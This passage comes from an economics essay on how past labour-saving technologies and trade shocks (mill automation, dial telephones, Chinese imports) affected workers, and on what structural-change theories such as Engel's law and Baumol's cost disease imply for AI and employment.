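Acemoglu and Johnson draw on Thompson to consider power, which Ricardo largely ignored. Handloom weavers sold cloth and could often find another buyer, but mill hands sold their labour, and mill owners in the same district reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had left a rival. The state stopped workers from combining to raise wages but did not stop employers from combining against them. Workers who could neither bargain together nor credibly threaten to leave had little influence over their pay.

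Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new tasks and workers' power to claim a share spread the gains, and that the two arrived together only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair and clerical work, while more men gained the vote and unions gained the power to negotiate.

This argument fits the weavers' history well but the national figures less well. Allen's social tables, as Crafts reports them, show that lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Crafts takes this as a sign that new tasks were already multiplying. Real product wages, which measure pay against the price of what workers produce, also kept up with output per worker between 1800 and 1830, when few workers had any political or legal power, so a wage that lagged behind food prices does not show that the employer kept the difference.

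The Economist adds that the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only once wages were rising in the 1840s, so prosperity may have increased workers' power as well as resulting from it. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, that power still matters for things the labour share leaves out, such as hours and safety.

### Food, war and population

Critics of the pessimistic reading say machines were not the main reason wages grew slowly. The Economist blames wars and grain tariffs, and ITIF adds bad harvests and the debt Britain was still repaying after the Napoleonic Wars.

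Allen considered war and the grain tariffs but left them out because his model matches the path of wages without them. That does not prove they were harmless. Food prices matter most for the gap between the two measures of the average wage and least for the weavers, whose money income fell by more than half.

The evidence on population growth is stronger. Growth sped up from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Studies of earlier centuries suggest that Britain could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 the country had about 35% more people than that rate would have produced. In the old economy, each extra 1% of population lowered wages by about 0.7%. Crafts calculates from this that real wages should have fallen by about 25%, but they rose by 11.6%.

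On this view, the new technology saved workers from a large fall in pay. Allen's simulation without population growth also supports the idea that population growth held wages down, though in his model it did so through a shortage of capital rather than land.

Crafts also estimates the productivity gains that workers, capital owners and landowners could share. Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that remains after allowing for additional workers, capital and land. It also equals the average growth of wages, profit rates and rents, weighted by their shares of income, because any gain in productivity becomes someone's income. Between 1800 and 1830, real product wages grew by 0.59% a year, the profit rate fell by 0.21% a year and rents rose by 1.6% a year. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, total factor productivity grew by 0.54% a year. If workers had received all of that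 gain, their wages would have grown by only 0.9% a year.

Growth was slow because few people worked with the new machines. Steam spread slowly, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers.

### What each reading implies for AI

If Allen is right, an Engels' pause caused by AI could come from a shortage of capital and end when investment catches up. *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' Pause Recur?"), a 2026 Caixin essay by Li Jia and Zhang Dandan, applies this argument to AI. Computing power, electricity and infrastructure are scarce now and earn high returns, as mills once did. Modern capital markets can raise money much faster than Georgian mill owners could, so the shortage need not last for decades, but physical bottlenecks and concentrated ownership could still keep the returns with a few owners.

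It is harder to say whether more capital would then help workers. British machines needed people to run them, so building more machines eventually raised wages. AI can assist people or replace them, and if firms mostly use it to replace them, further investment would not end the pause in wage growth. Caixin concludes that the outcome depends largely on how people use AI.

Acemoglu and Johnson agree that this is a choice, and would like AI to give workers better information for solving problems. Kishtainy says AI tools could increase the need for teachers and doctors. The British record supports the milder claim that one trade can be ruined while output booms, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the average worker was cheated of the gains.

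Output per worker in Britain grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, so the period doesn't show what happens when machines raise productivity quickly by replacing labour. Crafts wrote that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere". His reading is often taken as reassurance, and ITIF uses the same slow productivity figures to dismiss fears of a new pause, but Britain's history neither confirms nor rules out a fall in labour's share from AI.

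The difference between the two price indexes will matter for AI too. If AI makes software and legal drafting cheap while rent and childcare stay expensive, workers in those trades could keep their share of what their firms earn and still feel no better off. Someone looking only at wages after living costs would blame employers, while the labour share alone would give no sign of a problem.

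## Studies of particular trades, generations and places

Economists have studied who adjusted when work changed by following people born in the same decade, women in a single occupation, towns whose products China began to make more cheaply, and individual workers whose pay appears in government records. In most of these studies, people who had not yet started work adjusted more easily than people already in the disappearing jobs.

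### Leaving farming by never starting

Occupation counts alone do not show whether farmers took other jobs or retired while their children became clerks. But censuses also record ages, so economists can follow a generation, such as people born in the 1870s, from one census to the next and check whether its members left farming.

In an invented example, a workforce has 50 older and 50 younger people. Thirty of the older people and 20 of the younger ones work in farming, so farming's share is 50%. Twenty years later, the older group has retired and 50 new people have started work. Fifteen of the original younger group still farm, as do ten of the new workers, so farming's share is 25%. If the five people who left farming had stayed, the share would have been 30%. Departures therefore account for 5 points of the fall, and the replacement of one generation by another accounts for the other 20.

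A chapter of Vindas Quesada's *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation* (2019), written with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman, splits the change in a sector's share of workers into two sums, Σ n·Δe + Σ Δn·e. Here n is a generation's share of the workforce, e is the share of that generation working in the sector, and Δ marks a change between two censuses. The first sum measures the effect of people moving between sectors, and the second measures the effect of younger generations replacing older ones.

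In American censuses from 1870 to 2010, replacement accounted for 71% of the change in farming's share, 36% of the change in manufacturing's and 41% of the change in services'. For the three sectors together, it accounted for 53%, both in the United States and in a sample of 59 other countries. In those other countries, it accounted for 66% of the change in farming.

Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, found that half of the movement between sectors within generations happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. Older workers contributed less mainly because fewer of them were still working, so the finding does not prove that they were unable to move. Among those still working, the shift between sectors slowed until age 40 or 50 and then picked up again.

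Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries and found a smaller role for replacement. The share working in farming fell by an average of 2.1% a year, but by only 0.9% a year within a generation, so replacement accounts for 56% of the decline. Countries differed greatly. In Brazil, men of every generation left farming over time. In Indonesia, few did, and the share fell because each new generation contained fewer farmers.

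Some of the gap between generations may come from age, since a farmer of 55 has more to lose by moving than one of 25. Economists cannot simply subtract the effect of age, because a man's birth year and the census year together fix his age. Porzio and colleagues therefore assumed that age makes no difference at around 29, early in a man's career. On that assumption, the replacement of older farmers by young people who never took up farming explains 38% of the decline. Estimates of this share range from about two-fifths to seven-tenths, depending on the country, the method and whether the sample includes women.

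Economists also disagree about why young people went into work other than farming. Porzio and colleagues credit schooling. When a generation had an extra year of it, about 10% fewer of its members farmed than its country's trend would predict. The economists also looked at 33 school reforms and 77 political events that might have affected schools. For example, schooling stagnated during Mozambique's war of independence, from 1964 to 1975, and the children affected were more likely to farm as adults.

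Vindas Quesada and co-authors instead emphasise the cost of retraining in mid-career. They found that differences in sex, marital status and education explained only 16% of the American movement between sectors. But they sorted education into four levels, which would miss improvements in what schools taught, so both explanations could be partly right.

If the young adapted because they, unlike older workers, didn't face high retraining costs, today's school-leavers should manage the transition to AI as long as it leaves them jobs to enter. If the young adapted because school had prepared them for factories and offices, today's young people will need teachers who know which skills AI will leave valuable.

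### Transitions shorter than a working life

An occupation can shrink slowly through retirement, without dismissals. If people work for 45 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age, it would lose one in 45 of its original workers each year after employers stopped hiring, or 22% in a decade. Farming's share of American workers fell by an average of 21% a decade between 1880 and 1960, so retirement could in principle have produced most of the decline.

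If an occupation loses a fraction d of its jobs in T years, at least d − T/45 of its workers have to leave before retirement. An occupation can halve over 30 years without pushing anyone out. If it halves in ten years, at least 28% of its workers have to leave before retirement, and if it halves in five years, at least 39% do.

Young people also cannot fill new occupations faster than they reach working age. On the same assumptions, entrants make up about 2.2% of the workforce each year. Even if all of them avoided the shrinking occupations, they could shift no more than 22 percentage points of employment in a decade. South Korea's farming share fell by nearly 17 points a decade between 1963 and 1990, not far below this limit, though Korea's growing workforce gave it more young entrants. Vindas Quesada cites earlier work by Kim and Topel that also found replacement central to Korea's move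 out of farming.

Occupations shrink faster than retirement alone would allow, because people also leave to raise children or take better jobs. Where turnover is high, an employer can cut staff quickly without dismissing anyone. But the people who leave benefit only if somebody else is hiring.

Young people also have to guess which jobs will last. In a model by Vindas Quesada and co-authors, they choose growing sectors because they expect wages there to rise over their careers. When productivity growth in farming and manufacturing unexpectedly and permanently becomes 50% faster in the model, more young people enter services, which lowers service wages at first. They can expect to make up the loss later in their careers, but older service workers cannot, and retraining costs keep many of them from switching sectors. A sudden speed-up can therefore hurt older workers even in the sector that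 is growing.

This result depends on strong assumptions, including that retraining is almost impossible for the oldest workers and that people hardly change what they buy when prices change. The models are an even poorer guide to the speed of a transition. In Schoellman and Hobijn's 2017 version, the model made change much slower than the standard growth model does, while in the 2019 chapter retraining costs made change faster.

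### The telephone operators

The American telephone operator is a well-documented case of a common job that disappeared abruptly, one town at a time. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers dialed and equipment at the telephone exchange made the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that inventors had developed the technology in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, began adopting it only in the late 1910s.

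In 1920 AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for women. Over the next 20 years the industry mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the network. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, and neighbouring cities could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924 and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. They allowed for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier. Before the switch, women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups.

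When a city switched to automatic exchanges, the number of young telephone operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%. National figures would have hidden this drop. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it, and it still had 153,000 in 1940.

To find out what happened to the women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them from one census to the next, although many had married and changed their names. They used family trees that members of the public had built on a genealogy website. They matched each operator with working women of similar age, race and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, and then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not. These are the estimated effects of the switch on operators at the next census,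 ten years later, in percentage points:

| Age at the first census | Chance of still being a telephone-company operator | Chance of having paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −4.1 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | −6.6 |

The effect on paid work for women aged 21 to 25 is too small to distinguish from chance. The losses were largest among older women, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job. Former operators who were still working were about 10 percentage points more likely than their counterparts elsewhere to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures understate the shock to those who wanted to stay, because most operators left within ten years with or without the dial.

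A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them in other cities, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

The next cohort of young women did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which telephone companies recruited most of their operators. Automation removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of this group in a city, but the share of the group in work barely changed from around 40%, with an estimated rise of 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is wide enough that the share could have fallen by as much as the loss of operator jobs, though this is unlikely.

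Among young women with jobs, the share who were telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a city switched to dial telephones. The share in secretarial and typing work rose by 0.5 points, and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, who earned less. The mix of jobs young women held therefore paid slightly less on average than before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but their wage data come only from the 1940 census and are too thin to rule out changes of up to 10% either way.

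The new jobs seem to have come from other employers finding uses for the available women. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not previously employed any in that city, as when a medical practice hired its first stenographer. The jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls in the way that new weaving jobs in the 1780s had come from cheap yarn. Telephone companies often raised their rates after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. But displacement tended to outweigh the new hiring where demand was weak, as in cities that the Great Depression hit hard, and in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing.

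### Earnings when a new technology matches a worker's skills

The operators belonged to one occupation, and the census did not directly record their pay. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2019) covers the whole American workforce. It uses software to score each occupation by how closely descriptions of its tasks match the wording of breakthrough patents. The occupation that includes glass blowers, for example, scores highly in the early 1900s because of patents such as one for a method of making glass sheets. Machines of that kind closed many hand-blowing plants and cut blowers' wages by 40%.

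The economists then linked the scores to Social Security earnings records from the early 1990s onwards, which let them follow each worker for five years, even through a change of employer or occupation. Because the scores vary by industry as well as occupation, they could compare people who did the same job in industries where patents had and had not come close to their work.

Workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average worker and one in the top sixth) earned about 2% less over the next five years. The loss was similar in manufacturing and services, and for people with and without a college degree. It was larger in routine jobs and smallest in jobs that depend on dealing with people.

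Older workers lost more than the 2% average, and the best-paid people in each occupation and industry lost more than twice the average. The pattern held after Kogan and colleagues allowed for age, location and union membership, and it was strongest in occupations that require long experience. These findings count against the explanation that employers aimed new machines at people they considered overpaid. Kogan and colleagues conclude that the most skilled workers had more to lose when their particular skills went out of date.

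When breakthroughs in a worker's industry had little in common with the worker's own tasks, earnings rose for all groups, and most for the best paid. A senior engineer could therefore gain from one invention and lose from another that was closer to the engineer's own work.

In Sweden, by contrast, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2018) found that workers in occupations that shrank unexpectedly lost 2% to 5% of average cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013, compared with similar workers in other occupations. The lowest-paid workers in each occupation lost considerably more, as much as 8% to 11% in another version of the paper.

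The two studies may be measuring different things. A patent that matches a task can make a specialist's skills obsolete without closing the occupation, and people at the top then lose the extra pay those skills earned them. When a whole occupation shrinks, employers are likely to keep their best people and dismiss the rest. AI could have either effect, so neither study shows whether senior or junior staff would lose more.

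The modest averages also depend on their time and place. In both countries, most of the economy was still hiring while particular occupations declined.

### Places that competed with Chinese imports

The best-known American studies of local adjustment concern trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the growth of imports from China as a sudden shock to manufacturing towns, and economists often use their findings to suggest what rapid technological change might do. *The China Syndrome* (2013) divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents both live and work, and follows them from 1990 to 2007.

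The economists estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it started with. If a zone has a tenth of the country's furniture workers and furniture imports from China rise by $1 billion, the method assigns $100 million of the increase to that zone. If the zone has 50,000 workers, its exposure is $2,000 per worker. A housing boom or other rise in American demand could also have increased imports from China, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to predict American imports.

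Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.6% of the working-age population. Unemployment rose, more people stopped looking for work, wages fell, and the government paid more in disability and other benefits. Few people moved away. The zones that lost factories did not quickly replace the lost jobs, and people there fared much worse than the young women in the cities where AT&T installed dials.

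Autor, Dorn and Hanson returned to the question in *Places versus People* (2025), written with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler. They used records of employers and employees from 2000 to 2019 to see whether recovering towns were employing their former factory workers or other people. After 2010, total employment in the exposed places more than recovered, but the share of residents in work stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking.

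Former factory workers contributed very little to the recovery. It came mostly from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. The new workers were more often women, Hispanic or college-educated, and many found relatively low-paid jobs in health care, education, shops and hospitality. The original workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully regained their lost earnings. Fewer people moved into or out of the affected places.

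A place can therefore recover while many of its workers do not. Judged only by total employment, a hard-hit town had recovered by 2019. But the recovery took a decade, and many workers lost years of pay that the town's later growth did not restore.

The effects of trade are an imperfect guide to the effects of technology. When production moves to China, wages, orders to local suppliers and profits can all leave the town. A factory that automates may stay open, keep buying locally and employ people to run the machines. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), by the same three economists, compared the effects of trade and technology directly. Places exposed to Chinese imports lost employment, while places with many routine jobs that computers could do kept their overall employment but saw jobs shift towards the top and bottom of the pay scale.

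That comparison is a reason not to read the China results as a forecast for AI. It is less reassuring than it looks, because a sudden technological shock might resemble the trade shock more closely. Computers took over routine work gradually, while Chinese imports rose quickly after 2001. In addition, if a firm replaces its local office staff with an AI service, the fee goes to a company elsewhere, much as payments for imports do.

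### What comparisons between places leave out

These studies compare people or places that a shock hit hard with others that it hit less. Anything that affected both groups equally drops out of the comparison. This helps when the common factor is something like a recession, which would otherwise distort the results, but it also removes any effect the technology had on the whole country.

Suppose a machine removes 3% of jobs in the towns that adopt it and 1% everywhere else, because displaced workers buy less from other towns. Comparing the two groups of towns shows a loss of 2%, which is too small. Now suppose the machine still removes 3% of jobs in the adopting towns but also makes goods cheaper, which creates 1% more jobs in every town. The adopting towns lose 2% overall and the others gain 1%, so the comparison shows a loss of 3%, but if the adopting towns have a tenth of the country's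 jobs, national employment has grown by 0.7%.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. They added up local effects, so the estimate leaves out gains or losses that all areas shared, such as cheaper goods.

Changes in wages and prices can also shrink an effect that looks large in isolation. Porzio and colleagues calculate that the spread of schooling and other skills would explain about 40% of the exit from farming if wages and prices had stayed the same. But when fewer people want to farm, farm wages and food prices rise, which keeps some people in farming. Allowing for this cuts the figure to about 20%.

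The largest gap in the evidence is about shocks that hit many occupations and regions together. Displaced telephone operators, and the young women who would have replaced them, could find other work because mechanical switching removed under 2% of young women's jobs in a typical city, and more than nine in ten of the smaller cities had not adopted it by 1940. Typing and office work were also expanding. Generative AI can help with typing, answering customers and keeping records, and firms everywhere can buy it at the same time. The office jobs that took in would-be operators are among those it could affect.

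Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI might affect a larger share of employment than mechanical telephone switching did. They also argue that mechanical switching was a severe test, because it replaced labour outright and did so more abruptly than seems likely for most jobs at risk today. This second argument was stronger in 2024, before firms began handing whole pieces of work to AI agents, but it still holds where managers, customers or regulators slow the change.

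A shock that reached every place at once would also be harder to measure, because no unaffected place would be left for comparison, as Lowell was for Lawrence. Economists could still compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. But if employment fell by 7% in the first group and 5% in the second, they would report an effect of two percentage points and miss the 5% fall common to both.

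## Theories of why workers moved from farms to factories to services

Young women who might have become telephone operators found other work because offices and restaurants were hiring. Economists have two main explanations of why some sectors hire while others shed workers. One is that people buy different things as they grow richer, and the other is that productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others. Both fit much of the historical record, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

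### Engel's law

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel reported that richer families spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. Economists call this Engel's law. (Engels' pause is named after a different man, Friedrich Engels.) Suppose a family earns £100 a week and spends £60 on food. If its income doubles and it buys 40% more food, it spends £84, which is 42% of its new income. It now has £116 for everything else, up from £40.

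Employment shifts with this spending. If productivity doubled in every sector, relative prices would stay the same, but a country of such families would need only 42% of its workers on farms, down from 60%. Engel's law can therefore move workers off farms even if productivity grows no faster in farming than in other sectors.

### Baumol's cost disease

The second explanation works even if rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) splits the economy into a progressive sector, where new technology keeps raising output per worker, and a stagnant one, where it doesn't. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 toys an hour, a barber does two haircuts an hour, and both earn £10. A toy then costs £1 and a haircut £5. New machines double the factory worker's output to 20 toys, and the wage rises to £20. Barbers will leave for the factory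 unless they earn £20 too, so the price of a haircut has to rise to £10, even though barbers still do two an hour.

Economists call this rise in the relative cost of slowly improving work Baumol's cost disease. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus tested it on American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices clearly rose and output fell in the slowly improving industries relative to the rest.

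Where people work also depends on how customers respond to higher prices. If enough customers respond to expensive haircuts by getting fewer of them, barbers will lose their jobs. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly people switch between two products when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in a product's relative price raises its relative sales by about 5%. At an elasticity of 2, it raises them by about 20%. For a single small industry, the elasticity of substitution is nearly the same as the price elasticity of demand.

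### The two-sector formula

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, worked out what this implies for jobs in any number of sectors. With two sectors the steps are short. Let A₁ and A₂ be output per worker and ε the elasticity of substitution. Workers can move, so they earn the same wage in both sectors, and the price of product 1 relative to product 2 is A₂/A₁. Buyers respond by buying the two products in a ratio proportional to (A₁/A₂)^ε. Dividing each quantity by output per worker gives the number of workers needed, so the ratio of workers is proportional to (A₁/A₂)^(ε−1). Sector 1's share of all workers is

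b₁A₁^(ε−1) / (b₁A₁^(ε−1) + b₂A₂^(ε−1)),

where the weights b₁ and b₂ stand for how much people want each product.

If the weights are equal and both productivities start at 1, workers split 50/50. Suppose productivity in sector 1 then doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, sector 1's term in the formula becomes 2^(−0.5), or 0.707, and its share of workers falls to 0.707/1.707, or 41%. At an elasticity of 2, its term becomes 2 and its share rises to 2/3, or 67%. At an elasticity of 1, the split stays 50/50.

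In the first case, people do buy more of the cheaper product. Sector 1's output rises by 66%, but each of its workers can make 100% more, so it needs fewer workers. The other sector's output rises by 17% because workers have moved into it.

The formula assumes that everybody has a job and that changing sectors costs nothing. It shows which sectors workers end up in, but not whether a 55-year-old steelworker can find work in one of them.

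Baumol also expected economic growth to fall towards zero as workers moved into the stagnant sector. Ngai and Pissarides, who measured output in terms of manufactured goods, found that growth need not slow this way, because the fast-improving sector also makes the machines that every sector uses. Gollin and Kaboski (2024) point out in *New Views of Structural Transformation* that rich service economies have kept growing at nearly the same long-run rate.

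### Why manufacturing's share rose and then fell

With three sectors, differences in productivity growth alone can make manufacturing's share of jobs rise and then fall. Suppose that in an invented economy with an elasticity of 0.5, 70% of people work in farming, 20% in manufacturing and 10% in services. In each generation, productivity quadruples in farming, doubles in manufacturing and stays the same in services. After three generations, the shares are 34%, 27% and 39%. After six, they are 8%, 18% and 74%. Manufacturing gains workers as long as its productivity grows more slowly than the average. But as people move into services, average productivity growth slows, until manufacturing is growing faster than the average and starts to lose workers.

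The English record fits this surprisingly well. Men moved into industry in the seventeenth century, when it was improving more slowly than other sectors. After about 1750 industry was improving faster than the others, and men leaving farming went mainly into services.

But when Ngai and Pissarides compared the model with American history in an earlier draft, *Balanced Growth with Structural Change* (2004), it predicted a slower decline in farming than actually happened. They concluded that explaining the decline probably required something extra, such as Engel's law.

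Economists still disagree about how much of the shift came from rising incomes and how much from changing prices. American manufacturing's share of jobs has fallen since the 1950s, while its share of output, measured at constant prices, has stayed the same. One possible explanation is that the elasticity of substitution between manufactured goods and services is close to zero, so people buy them in fixed proportions whatever they cost. Another is that cheaper goods led people to buy relatively more of them, while higher incomes shifted spending towards services by about as much. Both explanations fit the national totals, which makes them hard to tell apart.

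Rich and poor families who shop in the same year face similar prices, so much of the difference in what they buy comes from income. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) used household data from the United States and India, along with national figures for 39 countries, and concluded that income effects explain most of the movement between sectors. The economist Alex Imas puts their estimate at over 75% in his essay *What will be scarce?*. Ngai and Pissarides cite older studies that favour productivity differences, at least for the shift from manufacturing to services. The household evidence is more direct, and it covers the move out of farming, where the productivity explanation is weakest.

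### Textiles, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers, and steelworks had over 500,000. By 2011 the mills had 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, points out that both industries and car-making had earlier added jobs for decades while their productivity rose fast.

Bessen argues that neither of the usual explanations can account for the earlier growth in manufacturing employment. During the nineteenth century, output per worker grew by about 3% a year in American cotton and steel and by 2.3% to 2.6% a year in grain farming. If the elasticity had been below one, workers should have moved from the mills to the farms. Engel's law doesn't fit cotton either, because Americans' consumption of cloth, supposedly a necessity, rose a hundredfold over the century. Productivity rose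 only thirtyfold, so the industry needed over three times as much labour.

Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand itself changes as prices fall. The idea goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that when stone becomes cheaper, people use it for things they used to build from brick or wood. Similarly, a family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes but buys curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses affordable. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all the cloth they can use, so further price cuts add little demand.

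Bessen fitted a demand curve of this kind to each industry and estimated the price elasticity at the beginning and end of the data:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

If competition passes productivity gains on to buyers, employment changes in proportion to productivity raised to the power ε − 1, as in the two-sector formula. At the 1810 elasticity, a 10% rise in productivity would have created about 11% more jobs in cotton. At the 1995 elasticity, the same rise would have removed about 9% of them. Car-making jobs peaked nearly a century after textile jobs, and the rise and fall of manufacturing employment as a whole is the sum of the changes in many such industries.

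Bessen calls these elasticities very rough. The fitted curves follow employment closely, apart from events such as the Great Depression and the later growth of imports, but a flexible curve can easily fit three series that change smoothly over a century or more. The size of the price changes is more convincing evidence. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, so a theory that considered only income would leave out most of what happened to cloth.

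Fast technical change is therefore not always worse for workers than slow change. Where demand is still elastic, faster improvement creates jobs faster, though it also uses up the untapped demand sooner.

### Factories in countries that industrialised late

Industrial jobs peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 dollars. In India and many sub-Saharan African countries, they seem to have peaked at about $700. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, found these turning points by eye, but a statistical comparison of 42 countries showed a similar pattern. Since 1990, manufacturing's share of jobs has peaked at about a third of the income typical before then, and the peak has been lower. Latin America lost the most factory jobs for its income, while Asian countries largely avoided such losses.

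The two-sector formula cannot explain this on its own, because it assumes that a country buys what it makes. Zambia's factories are too small to affect the world price of shirts. If they improve quickly, they can sell more shirts abroad at the going price and hire more people, whatever the elasticity at home. In Rodrik's model of such a country, the share of workers in factories rises only if

(growth in factory productivity − growth in productivity elsewhere) + change in the world relative price of factory goods > 0.

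If productivity in a country's factories grows two percentage points a year faster than in the rest of its economy, but the relative price of factory goods falls by 3% a year, the factories lose workers. The price falls because factory productivity is rising fast in richer countries and in Asia. Rodrik says that poorer countries "imported" deindustrialisation in this way.

The same forces worked in South Korea's favour. Manufacturing took up as much as 40% of all hours worked there, but *Structural Transformation and Growth without Industrialisation* (Gollin, 2018) reports that its share of Koreans' spending stayed roughly flat. Exports must have made up much of the difference.

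Some economists dispute Rodrik's finding. Sen (2023), in *Varieties of Structural Transformation*, cites one study that contradicts it using newer data for developing countries, and another that found no fall in manufacturing's share of the world's jobs between 1970 and 2010. Gollin reports that the world share was also flat over roughly the two decades to 2018. The world share could stay flat even if manufacturing's share of jobs peaked early in many countries, provided factory work concentrated in a few very populous ones, such as China. The newer data for developing countries are a more serious challenge to Rodrik's finding, so premature deindustrialisation is better treated as a pattern in Latin America and parts of Africa than as a rule for every country that industrialises late.

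Rodrik worries more about where people go instead of factories. Finance and computing services can be as productive as factories, but they mostly hire educated people. In African cities, migrants from the countryside have crowded into trading and other small-scale services, where productivity is low.

### The condition that past transitions met

In the past, workers found new jobs because people wanted more from sectors where productivity lagged. These sectors were transport and shopkeeping in early nineteenth-century Britain, and offices, schools and hospitals in the twentieth-century United States.

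Slow productivity growth is not enough by itself to draw workers into a sector. Hand-spinners fell far behind machines, but their trade did not attract more workers, because machine-made yarn was a very close substitute for theirs. The elasticity of substitution is low between yarn and haircuts but extremely high between hand-spun and machine-spun yarn, and when it is high, the slower producer loses almost all its sales. People who need work must also be able to get jobs in the lagging sector. Health care and education grew in the American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition, but they mostly hired people other than the displaced factory workers.

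We also cannot assume that productivity growth in services as a whole will always lag. Between 1987 and 2016, American productivity grew faster in retail, wholesale trade and transport than in manufacturing, according to official figures that Gollin cites. Since the end of 2023, the sector absorbing workers has largely been health and social care, rather than services as a whole. Jobs there have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump*.

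Services also grew partly because more people took paid work. Duarte and Restuccia (2026), in *Aggregate Employment and the Rise of Services across Time and Countries*, estimate that rising total employment explains about a third of the growth of services in the average country, and up to half in countries where employment rose steadily. That part of the growth is not evidence that services can absorb workers displaced by machines.

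### If AI raises productivity in services too

Ngai and Pissarides's draft gives the arts and the legal profession as examples of Baumol's stagnant sector. AI can now draft contracts and produce illustrations, so a different sector may lag next.

Only relative productivity matters in the formula. If AI doubled output per worker everywhere, relative prices would stay the same, and under the formula no workers would move. But people would be twice as rich and, by Engel's law, would want a different mix of things. This is why the dispute over income and price effects matters for AI. If income effects dominate, workers will move towards whatever richer people want more of, even if productivity grows equally fast in every sector.

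AI is more likely to raise productivity unevenly. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 American industries over the next decade, with the largest expected in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. Suppose 40% of people work in knowledge services, 40% in other services and 20% in farming, factories and construction, and AI doubles productivity in knowledge services alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the shares become 32%, 45% and 23%, so some people would move back into farming, factories and construction. At an elasticity of 2, knowledge services would grow to 57% of jobs.

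Nobody yet knows how elastic demand will be for the things AI makes cheaper. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs. Legal services may be one such case, since many people who could use a lawyer never hire one because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms may cut jobs or wages if sales do not grow with productivity. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that American industries that use AI more tend to charge lower prices, which is the first step in Bessen's mechanism. But *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the rise in American productivity since late 2022, and that AI use explains little of it. Neither paper measures how much more customers buy when AI makes something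 cheaper.

Even a large rise in purchases might not help the people who do the work now. If chatbots provide cheap legal advice directly, people may use far more of it while lawyers sell less, as happened to the hand-spinners. The effect on lawyers then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the chatbot's advice and theirs, which may be high.

Poorer countries that sell services abroad could face Rodrik's problem again. A firm answering customer calls for foreign companies has to accept the world price. If AI lowers that price faster than the firm can raise its productivity, its workers will be worse off, even if demand for services at home rises.

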